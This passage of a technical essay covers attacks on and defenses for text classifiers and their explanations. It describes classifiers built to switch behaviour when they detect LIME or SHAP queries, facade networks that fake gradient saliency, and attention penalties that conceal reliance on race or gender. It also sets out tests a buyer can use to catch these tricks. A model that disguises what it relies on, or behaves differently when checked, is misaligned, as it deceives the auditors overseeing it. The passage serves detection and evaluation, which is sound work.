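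They tested it on three tables of data about people and places, not on text. One was COMPAS, which covers 6,172 defendants in Florida. The biased classifier labeled defendants high-risk based only on their race, but LIME ranked an irrelevant decoy feature first for every held-out defendant. SHAP ranked the decoy above race for 84% of them, or 67% when the harmless classifier used two decoys.

The combined model built to fool SHAP agreed with the biased model on only 91% of the defendants and 75% of the cases in a dataset about crime in US communities, because its detector mistook some real inputs for explanation queries. The version built to fool LIME always agreed with the biased model.

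Suppose the hidden rule gives the message "Orrin's shipment reaches the northern depot before dawn" a score of 0.05. The model sends fragments of the message to a harmless classifier, which gives them the same scores as in the earlier SHAP example and would have scored the full message 0.93.

| Word | SHAP value, no switching | SHAP value, switching on fragments |
|---|---:|---:|
| Orrin's | −0.50 | −0.11 |
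| the | 0.00 | −0.11 |

SHAP values must add up to the real score, so the calculation divides the missing 0.88 equally among the eight words, and the haulier's name gets the same value as "the". LIME values don't have to add up to the score. Only one of LIME's thousands of copies is the full message, so the name would get a value near zero.

### Misleading gradients and attention

Two other demonstrations used text. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) attacked saliency maps in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*. They trained a small second network, called a facade, to give every label about the same score while having large gradients on words they chose. Adding the facade's output to that of a normal BERT barely changes the predictions, but the facade dominates the gradients.

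A function can have steep slopes even if its value barely changes. For example, $0.01\sin(1000x)$ never moves more than 0.01 from zero, but its slope reaches 10. Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes along a path, so the positive and negative slopes largely cancel and this function can contribute at most 0.02.

The table shows how often a stop word, such as "the" or "of", had the highest attribution in one-sentence film reviews. For the last column, Wang and colleagues also retrained BERT so that its own gradients were small.

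| Method | Normal BERT | With facade | With facade, BERT retrained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient | 13.9% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 12.5% | 95.5% | 96.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.7% |

The first version with the facade labelled 92.2% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.7% for the normal model. The facade is also hard to spot in the weights. The merged network is the same size as BERT-large and runs on the same standard code, and a supplier can shuffle the rows and columns of its weights to hide where the networks were joined.

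Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained classifiers to keep attention away from chosen words. If $\alpha_i$ is the attention on word $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 for the forbidden words and 0 for the rest, they add this penalty to the loss:

$$R=-\lambda\ln\Big(1-\sum_i\alpha_i m_i\Big).$$

It is zero when the forbidden words get no attention and grows without limit as they approach all of it.

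One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Pruthi and colleagues had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so gender was a useful clue. An LSTM with attention was right 96.4% of the time and put 50.3% of its attention on words such as "she" and "Mr.". Training with the penalty cut that share to 0.08% without changing the accuracy. It hid BERT's use of these words just as easily.

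The classifier can still use the words because attention applies to vectors that already contain information from neighbouring words. In a similar task, identifying a person's gender, Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on the gendered words to exactly zero after training, and the LSTM still got over 99% right. A simpler network that can't combine information from neighbouring words before applying attention made the forbidden words' vectors longer instead. An attention weight of 0.001 on a vector a thousand times as long has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the original.

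### What the defenses caught

If a deceptive model can recognize the fragments an explanation method gives it, one defense is to use more realistic inputs. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) used a neural network to generate more realistic copies for LIME. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, tested three generators with both LIME and SHAP. They gave the attacker the same generators for training the detector, so this attacker knew the defense. A 2023 survey, *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, calls their approach focused sampling.

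Two of the generators made LIME much harder to fool on COMPAS and on German loan applications, but not on the communities data, which includes population shares that must add up to one. The generators probably didn't reproduce this constraint while the attacker's detector learned it. The third generator made LIME easier to fool. SHAP improved less than LIME. IME, an older sampling method for Shapley values, was fairly robust without any generator.

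A buyer has reason to question the model if the explanations rank the forbidden feature first for even a few real cases, so not every explanation needs to be right.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja left text to future work. The natural counterpart for text is a language model that fills in the deleted words. Grammar and meaning constrain a sentence tightly, but current language models handle those constraints well, so I expect this would work better than the table generators did.

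Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, look for the switch itself. Their method compares the label of each query with the labels of the 15 most similar real cases. If $d_{\text{same}}$ is the distance to the neighbours with the same label and $d_{\text{other}}$ the distance to the rest, the query's score is

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{same}}+d_{\text{other}}}.$$

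A low score means the label is out of place. The method then measures how much lower the scores are for explanation queries than for real inputs. A large gap suggests that the model follows a different rule when someone is checking it.

| Explanation method | Gap, honest models | Gap, deceptive models |
|---|---:|---:|
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |

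Some threshold therefore separates all the honest models from all the deceptive ones. For LIME, however, the margin is 0.01, about as large as the variation between repeated runs. A buyer would also have to choose the threshold without seeing these results. A second algorithm discards the suspicious queries and draws new ones. This mostly brought the hidden feature back into the explanations. Carmichael and Scheirer tested only the attack from Slack and colleagues, without adapting it to either algorithm. They also didn't test an occasionally deceptive model, and they used only tabular data.

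Comparing several explanation methods would have exposed the facade, since Integrated Gradients still pointed to the original words. Wang and colleagues recommend using methods that differ as much as possible, and note that misleading gradients don't affect LIME or SHAP. But they hadn't designed the facade to fool Integrated Gradients, and retraining BERT was enough to fool it nearly half the time. They leave open whether one model could fool every method. Sarpong and Commey's survey showed that explanations also disagree for models that haven't been manipulated, so disagreement is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove deception.

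Deletion tests are a poor safeguard here. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker who knows the test can dramatically raise a text model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on normal inputs. The attack again relies on shortened texts looking unlike real ones.

Swapping a word in a real document avoids that weakness. Schneider and colleagues prove that if two inputs differ only in one word and get different labels, an explanation that gives that word no importance in either case has left something out. If the model labels "Lydon's shipment reaches the northern depot before dawn" as relevant but not the same message with "Orrin's", the firm's name affects the label, even if the highlights don't show it. A supplier who knows about this test can't easily evade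 it, because the swapped message looks like any other message. The main difficulty is thinking of the right word to swap.

### What misleading explanations do to readers

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, studied 41 law students who knew something about bail decisions. They built a model that used race and gender to predict whether a defendant was risky, and showed each student either the model's actual rules or one of three simplified explanations. Each explanation matched the model's decisions at least 97% of the time. The students then said whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

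| What the student saw | Race and gender | Past jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---:|
| The model's own rules | included | left out | 9.1% |
| First explanation | left out | left out | 70% |
| Second explanation | included | included | 10% |
| Third explanation | left out | included | 88% |

With about ten students per group, the percentages are imprecise, but the difference between roughly 10% and 70% or more is too large to attribute to chance. The explanations could omit race and still match the model because other features are correlated with race, so a high rate of agreement with the model doesn't show that an explanation identifies the right causes. When six other participants could question the model interactively, only one trusted it. This result is encouraging, but the test was very small.

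There is less evidence on highlighted text. Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students 50 biographies for each kind of attention. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with the original attention and 0% with the manipulated attention, but they rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy, at 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00. In an experiment with 200 participants, Schneider and colleagues also found that altered highlights could fool people. They changed the displayed scores directly, which a supplier of highlighting software could do without changing the model. A program trained on labelled examples of such changes detected them with over 80% accuracy, but the forger in that test didn't adapt to the detector.

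These experiments measure what people believe about a model. *When AI Persuades* (2026) uses a related measure, asking people to rate their trust in correct answers with valid explanations and in wrong answers defended in the same style. An analyst would find it more useful to know how many relevant messages go unread.

### An acceptance check for a buyer

The buyer should ask for the weights, a description of the architecture and a representative sample of the training data. With the weights, the buyer can compute the highlights independently instead of relying on the supplier's display. The supplier should also state the settings behind its own highlights, such as what replaces a deleted word, as Sarpong and Commey recommend.

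Then the buyer can run three tests on real documents that the supplier has never seen.

1. Swap words that shouldn't affect the label, such as names of people and firms, and change all related words together. If one kind of swap changes no labels in 300 randomly chosen documents, the buyer can be 95% confident that it would change fewer than 1% of labels in similar documents.
2. Compute highlights with Integrated Gradients and with a deletion method that fills the gaps with plausible words. Wherever they disagree, swap the disputed words and see which ones change the score.
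3. Train an ordinary classifier on the same sample and compare how both models treat fragments and whole messages. The ordinary model gives a baseline for how oddly an honest classifier behaves on fragments.

A model can pass all three tests and still react to a name the buyer never tried or to a rare trigger phrase. Carmichael and Scheirer cite an attack by Noppel and colleagues in which a trigger changes both the prediction and the gradient-based explanation. Random documents would almost never contain such a trigger. The results also apply only to the version tested, so the buyer should record a checksum of the tested weights and repeat the tests after every update.

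## Testing a defense against an attacker who knows it

Even an honest supplier may overrate its own defense. Most papers on defenses use attacks that other researchers published before the defense existed, and such an attack can fail even when the defense makes the classifier no safer. TextFooler, for example, relies on the correct label's score falling a little before the label changes. A defense that hides this early fall stops TextFooler even if every harmful rewording would still fool the classifier.

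An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack to defeat it. A sender who cares enough to reword a message will try another method when the first one fails, so a tester has to try other methods too. Nasr and colleagues found in October 2025 that defenses for language models were much weaker against attacks designed to defeat those specific defenses.

Fixed sets of attacks also go out of date. The attacks in Wang and Lin's benchmark all predate 2021, while attacks written by language models, like those of Sultana and colleagues, can improve as the models improve.

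### The steps of a test

1. State a claim that a result could refute. "Robust to word swaps" is too vague. A better claim is "At least 90% of relevant messages keep their label when the sender may swap two words from the list, knows the defense and has a similar model".
2. Reproduce the results of the undefended classifier. Raina and colleagues measured 17.8% accuracy for an undefended DeBERTa under TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes. Wang and Lin, with the same collection of reviews and the same default settings, measured 9.9%. A defense should therefore be compared only with a baseline from the same code.
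3. Run the standard attacks, and run unguided edits as a control.
4. Find out what makes the attacks fail. Check whether the scores move when the search tries a new word. Then let the attacker replace every word with anything. If accuracy stays high even then, the search is at fault.
5. Design an attack that gets around that cause.
6. Raise the search budget until the results level off. If each fourfold increase in queries gives 58%, 44%, 38%, 37% and 37% accuracy (invented figures), 37% is the one to report. This step has to come after the fifth, because a search with nothing to guide it also levels off, at a much higher figure.
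7. Read a random sample of the successful texts and check that they keep their meaning.

The control in the third step can show that a guided attack is a poor measure of the worst case. In one test of RoBERTa, Chen and colleagues made at least 100 altered versions of each text. At the lightest level of editing, the model classified every version correctly for 66.3% of texts when its scores guided the edits, but for only 35.5% when the edits followed fixed rules without using the scores. Average accuracy over all the unguided versions was 90.1%, which is a better measure of performance on ordinary typing errors than against an attacker with 100 tries.

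Research on images offers two more signs that an attack's search is broken. *Keep It Real* (2025) studies defenses that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it. One did well against attacks that used its gradients, but its accuracy collapsed against attacks that had less information. Extra information should never make an attack weaker, so the gradients must have been misleading. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tests classifiers that read marks on ballots. An attack on one network did not grow steadily stronger as the limit on changes to the image rose. A larger limit still permits every smaller change, so a competent search can't do worse with it.

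Running several attacks helps only if the tester requires a document to survive all of them, since a real attacker can use whichever works. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine attacks in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing, even where the average had improved.

Checking whether altered texts keep their meaning can change the result a great deal. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 documents correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 600 of those. Readers check 100 of the 600 altered texts and find that 30 keep their meaning. That suggests about 180 valid successes, with a 95% range of roughly 126 to 234. But subtracting only those 180 from the 900 would overstate the defense's robustness, because the search stopped at the first success for each document and might have found a valid one later. The tester should remove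 the swaps that changed the meaning from the permitted set and run the attack again.

### How overconfidence stops a search

Raina and colleagues describe an "illusion of robustness" in text classification, where a classifier looks robust because its scores are so extreme that an attacker's search can't identify which swaps help.

The table shows this for the depot message. The logit gap is the logit for "relevant" minus the logit for "irrelevant". The last two columns multiply every gap by 25, which is the same as using a temperature of 0.04. All values are invented.

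| Change to the message | Logit gap | Score for "relevant" | Gap × 25 | New score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 2.59 | 0.93 | 64.7 | 1 |
| "daybreak" for "dawn" | 2.31 | 0.91 | 57.8 | 1 |
| "warehouse" for "depot" | 1.39 | 0.80 | 34.7 | 1 |
| "delivery" for "shipment" | 0.85 | 0.70 | 21.2 | 1 |
| "delivery" and "warehouse" | −0.80 | 0.31 | −20.0 | 0.000000002 |

With the ordinary scores, a greedy search keeps "delivery" because that swap lowers the score most, then tries "warehouse" as well and changes the label. With the new scores, each swap on its own leaves the score at exactly 1, because computers usually store these scores as 32-bit numbers, which round to 1 once the gap exceeds about 17. All the swaps then tie, so the search may not keep "delivery", even though the same two swaps together still change the label.

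Raina and colleagues rescaled the scores of an ordinary DeBERTa classifier. Its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.82% to 54.35% on Rotten Tomatoes and from 31.63% to 84.79% on AG News. Rescaling never changes which label has the highest score, so the classifier still gave every possible text the same label, and its accuracy against the strongest possible attack can't have changed.

They also compared TextFooler's importance rankings of the words in each review before and after rescaling. The average rank correlation was only 0.29. With two labels, a larger gap always means a higher score, so rescaling would not have changed the rankings if the arithmetic were exact. Most of the change therefore probably comes from rounding. *Busting the Paper Ballot* traces the zero gradients in its image classifiers to the same limits of computer arithmetic.

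### Recalibrating the scores

A defense can produce extreme scores by accident. DDi-AT (Danskin's descent direction adversarial training) came from work on images. Ordinary adversarial training updates the weights using one harmful change per document, which can increase the loss on other harmful changes. DDi-AT finds several changes, combines their gradients into one update that should reduce the loss on all of them, and scales that update to a fixed length.

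Scaling every update to a fixed length made the DDi-AT model overconfident. On reviews altered by PWWS, its average confidence in its prediction was 99.91%, compared with 86.04% for the undefended model. When Raina and colleagues instead shortened only unusually long updates, average confidence fell to 86.12%. Fixed-length updates presumably keep pushing the logits apart after the model has learned the examples, whereas ordinary updates would have become tiny by then.

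To get around this, the tester chooses a new temperature $T_a$ that makes the scores fit a set of unaltered, labelled documents as well as possible:

$$T_a=\arg\min_T\sum_i -\ln p_{y_i}(x_i;T).$$

The attack then searches a copy of the classifier with its logits divided by $T_a$, and the tester runs the texts the attack finds through the original classifier. This is a fair test because the copy and the original always assign the same label. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), on models that screen text for safety, likewise points out that temperature scaling can neither create nor remove a change of label at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

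Here are the results for DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes. "Fixed-length updates" means the scaling step from DDi-AT.

| Training | Clean | TextFooler | TextFooler, recalibrated | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug, recalibrated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 88.96% | 17.82% | 17.80% | 20.11% | 20.05% |
| Ordinary, extreme scores | 88.96% | 54.35% | 17.82% | 65.60% | 21.64% |
| Ordinary, fixed-length updates | 88.56% | 47.22% | 18.79% | 59.10% | 21.11% |
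| PGD, fixed-length updates | 88.59% | 58.02% | 17.73% | 67.02% | 25.74% |
| DDi-AT | 87.90% | 56.54% | 18.36% | 66.73% | 22.89% |
| Temperature 200, fixed-length updates | 87.55% | 56.62% | 26.83% | 67.20% | 35.18% |

Recalibration shrinks DDi-AT's lead over the undefended model under TextFooler from 39 points to half a point. The model in the third row has no defense, yet its 47.22% accuracy would have looked excellent. Recalibration barely changes the accuracy of a defense with ordinary scores. For example, PGD without the scaling step had 19.92% accuracy under TextFooler before recalibration and 19.90% after.

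The idea behind DDi-AT may still have some value. The version in the table used three steps to search for each harmful change. A version with seven steps reached 31.21% accuracy under PWWS after recalibration, about 11 points above the undefended model.

A defense isn't necessarily robust just because one attempt at recalibration fails to help the attack. Raina and colleagues also made a model give scores close to 50% for both labels, and fitting the temperature to unaltered documents didn't help the attack. They had to search directly for the temperature at which the attack did best, which brought accuracy under TextFooler from 20.98% back down to 17.82%. Another standard recalibration method, Platt scaling, was so unstable that DDi-AT's accuracy varied by 32 points between runs when it was used.

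An outside attacker could use the first method almost unnoticed, because it requires only scores for ordinary texts. The direct search sends many similar queries, which a provider might detect. If the provider rounds the scores to 1, no temperature can restore the lost differences. The attacker can then attack a similar model or use a search that needs only labels and so isn't affected by extreme scores.

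The second option alone would have missed most of the problem. When Raina and colleagues used TextFooler to attack an undefended model and tried the resulting texts on DDi-AT, DDi-AT's accuracy was 52.47%. They don't report how well such texts transfer between two undefended models, so that accuracy may be partly due to TextFooler's texts transferring poorly in general. The sender of the depot message, who knows the defense, could instead train a similar model with DDi-AT, recalibrate it and attack that model.

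### Temperature methods after the check

Training at a raised temperature does better than DDi-AT in the table. After recalibration, the resulting model has 26.83% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 18.79% for the same training at a temperature of 1. Its gain over the ordinary model in the first row is 9 points with recalibration and would have looked like 39 without it. The 26.83% is imprecise because it is an average of three training runs with a standard deviation of 4.57 points, but accuracy also rose under the other three attacks.

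The gain depends on the data. With the full AG News training set, raising the temperature to 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.46% to 23.50%. With about a tenth of the training set, the same change raised accuracy from 32.33% to 38.33%. Raina and colleagues leave the reason for this difference to future work. On a collection of tweets labelled by emotion, a temperature of 20 made almost no difference.

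Wang and Lin report no recalibration in their later benchmark of temperature methods. The two groups' results can be roughly compared because both trained the same kinds of model on the same film reviews at a temperature of 10. The table gives accuracy under the TextFooler attack.

| Model | Temperature 1, not recalibrated | Temperature 10, not recalibrated | Temperature 1, recalibrated | Temperature 10, recalibrated |
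|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 3.94% | 35.27% | 21.01% | 25.88% |
| RoBERTa | 6.75% | 42.40% | 17.01% | 21.96% |
| DeBERTa | 9.94% | 47.84% | 18.79% | 23.23% |

The first two columns of figures come from Wang and Lin and the last two from Raina and colleagues. The gain is 31 to 38 points without the check and 4 to 5 points with it. The two groups also trained their models differently, so the check may not explain the whole gap. But Raina and colleagues saw a similar drop when they recalibrated a single model, so the best estimate of the real benefit is a few points.

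Wang and Lin's query counts also suggest that the model's scores gave the attacks little guidance. For BERT on SST-2, a higher training temperature raised TextFooler's average from 90 queries to 148 and TextBugger's from 41 to 96. Wang and Lin treat a higher count as a sign of robustness, but poor guidance would also raise it.

Nobody seems to have published a replication on text in 2025 or 2026. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports "enormous robustness" from high training temperatures, but on images and against gradient-based attacks. Extreme scores disrupt those attacks most, so the result needs the same check.

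### Randomized defenses

A classifier that hides random words gives a slightly different score each time it processes the same text. If an attacker's search scores the text only once before and once after a word swap, it may keep a useless swap or reject one that works by chance. The defense then looks stronger than it is because the search can't reliably tell which swaps help, much as with an overconfident classifier.

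The tester should instead estimate the average score

$$F(x)=\mathbb E_s\big[p_y(x\odot s)\big],$$

where $s$ is the random mask and $p_y$ the score of the correct label. Suppose each copy shows a tenth of the words, and a swap lowers the score by 0.2 whenever the new word is visible. The average then falls by only 0.02. If scores vary between copies with a standard deviation of 0.2, it takes about 800 copies of each text before the fall is twice its standard error.

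Using the same masks for both texts greatly reduces the number of copies needed. When a mask hides the swapped word, the two masked copies are identical, so the classifier's outputs on them differ by zero. The differences across all copies have a standard deviation of 0.06, so 36 copies are enough.

The search tries many texts and stops when a vote happens to give one the wrong label, so the tester should classify that text again several times with fresh masks. If it gets the wrong label in 30% of those votes, it counts as 0.3 of a success for a sender who has one chance. A sender who can send it five times has an 83% chance of getting it through at least once. If the software always uses the same masks, the test should use them too, because an attacker who learns them faces no randomness.

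*Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) compares several randomized defenses for detectors of machine-written text. The A2T attack succeeded 45.5% of the time against the undefended detector, 11.2% against RanMASK and 6.2% against CERT-ED. A2T uses gradients to choose its word swaps and was not designed for randomized classifiers, so an attack that averages over the masks might succeed more often.

### Certified defenses

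One counterexample can refute a certificate, so the tester should attack the certified documents with permitted changes. If even one attack succeeds against interval bounds, the mathematics or the code is wrong. Randomized smoothing can produce a few false certificates at the stated confidence level, but more than that also points to a mistake.

An attack may miss such a mistake, so the proof code needs its own tests:

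- On very short texts, try every permitted change and compare the true minimum score with the bound. The bound may be lower but never higher. In the earlier 20-word example, RanMASK's formula guaranteed 54% of the votes when an attacker could leave only 48%, and this test would have exposed it.
- On longer texts, run random permitted rewordings through the network and check that every number stays within its interval at every layer.
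- Check that the certified classifier and the deployed one split text into tokens in the same way and use the same weights.
- Treat a certificate with a tiny margin as a failure, because rounding alone could have produced it.

The tester should then try changes that the certificate doesn't cover. If it covers synonyms, these would include typos, insertions and paraphrases. A successful attack of this kind doesn't refute the certificate, but a real sender can use the same changes, and the analyst needs to know how likely the sender is to succeed. These attacks also show whether training for the certificate made the classifier weaker against other changes.

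### Attacks on the label and the highlights together

Most attacks target either the label or the explanation. The attack by Ivankay and colleagues, for example, changes which words the explanation highlights but keeps the label the same. But an attacker might want both a wrong label and highlights that raise no suspicion.

*Attacking interpretable NLP systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues, 2025) presents AdvChar, a joint attack on text that makes the label wrong while keeping the highlights close to those of the original. The attacker can submit any text and see both the label and the highlights, but not the model's internals. AdvChar uses the highlights to find the most important words, then replaces characters in them with similar-looking ones.

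In tests on seven language models with SHAP, LIME and saliency maps, the attack changed two characters per text on average. Its highest success rates across many combinations were 79% on SST-2 and AG News and 80% on Yahoo! Answers, so typical rates were lower.

Even an attack that targets only the label may leave the highlights much the same, since changing two characters leaves most of the text intact. A test of attacks on both the label and the explanation should therefore include a label-only attack for comparison. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) does this for sensor-like data and adds random changes as a second control. Its joint attack forced the chosen label while keeping the explanation close to the original, so a stable explanation is poor evidence that the label is right.

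The sender of the depot message wants the label "irrelevant" and highlights on words such as "reaches" and "before". AdvChar's goal would not suit this sender, because somebody spot-checking the rejected messages would have a reason to read on if "shipment" and "depot" were highlighted. A test for this analyst should count an attack as a success only if a single rewording produces both the label and the highlights the sender wants.

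Testing the label and the highlights separately doesn't show how many messages have a single rewording that produces both a wrong label and harmless highlights. Suppose that, out of 1,000 relevant messages, an attack on the label succeeds for 200 and an attack on the highlights succeeds for 250. The number with such a rewording could be anywhere from 0 to 200. If the sender needs only one of the two results, the number is between 250 and 450. For the depot message, the tester can check the label and the highlights for all 24 permitted wordings.

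As in tests of the highlights alone, LIME and other random methods need a fresh run on the final text.

### Errors in the reported figures

A reader can catch many mistakes without repeating the experiment. If the clean accuracy and the attack's success rate refer to the same documents, then

$$\text{accuracy under attack}=\text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{success rate}).$$

Wang and Lin report 91.54% clean accuracy and a 92.80% attack success rate for the undefended BERT on SST-2. Multiplying the clean accuracy by the attack's 7.20% failure rate gives 6.59%, which matches the accuracy they report under attack. When the calculated and reported accuracies don't match, the figures probably come from different samples or use different denominators.

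| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Wrong denominator | Accuracy under attack exceeds clean accuracy, as for S-GBT in the work of Bouri and colleagues |
| Only correctly classified inputs | Clean accuracy reads 100%, or the number of tested documents differs between defenses |
| Small sample | The paper gives no sample size, or every percentage is a multiple of 1 or 2 |
| Default search limits | The paper names an attack but no query limit, and shows no results for larger budgets |
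| Copied figures | Two results agree to the last digit |

Testing only correctly classified inputs is a reasonable way to save time, since there is no need to attack a document that is already misclassified. But comparing the results across defenses is an error, because a classifier that gets only the easiest 60% of documents right is tested on easier documents than one that gets 90% right.

Copying errors also occur in careful papers. In one table by Raina and colleagues, FreeLB's accuracy under the BAE attack rises from 32.52% to 88.74% after recalibration. Its clean accuracy is also 88.74%, so someone probably copied the wrong cell. Their recalibrated figures for ASCC are identical with and without fixed-length updates, including the standard deviations, which is unlikely for two separately trained sets of models. The rows for DDi-AT and PGD are therefore better evidence.

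### What a test on 1,000 documents can show

If a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen documents survives the attack, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side. With 1,000 documents and 50% accuracy, that is 3.1 points either way. At 18% accuracy it is 2.4 points. With only 100 documents and 50% accuracy, it is almost 10 points, more than many published differences between defenses.

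Suppose defense A keeps 54% accuracy under attack and defense B keeps 51%. If each faced its own 1,000 documents, the difference of 3 points has a margin of 4.4, so B may really be the better one. If both faced the same documents, only those on which they disagree matter. Let $b$ be the number that survive only with A, and $c$ the number that survive only with B. The standard error of the difference is

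$$\frac1n\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With $b=70$ and $c=40$, the margin is 2.0 points and A is probably better on documents like these. With $b=230$ and $c=200$, the difference is still 3 points but the margin is 4.1 points. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the two percentages.

Using whole test sets, as Wang and Lin did, narrows these margins but doesn't reduce variation between training runs. For the model trained at a temperature of 200, the sampling error on the 1,066 test reviews is about 1.4 points, while the standard deviation between runs was 4.6 points. Training several more copies of that model would therefore help more than finding more test reviews.
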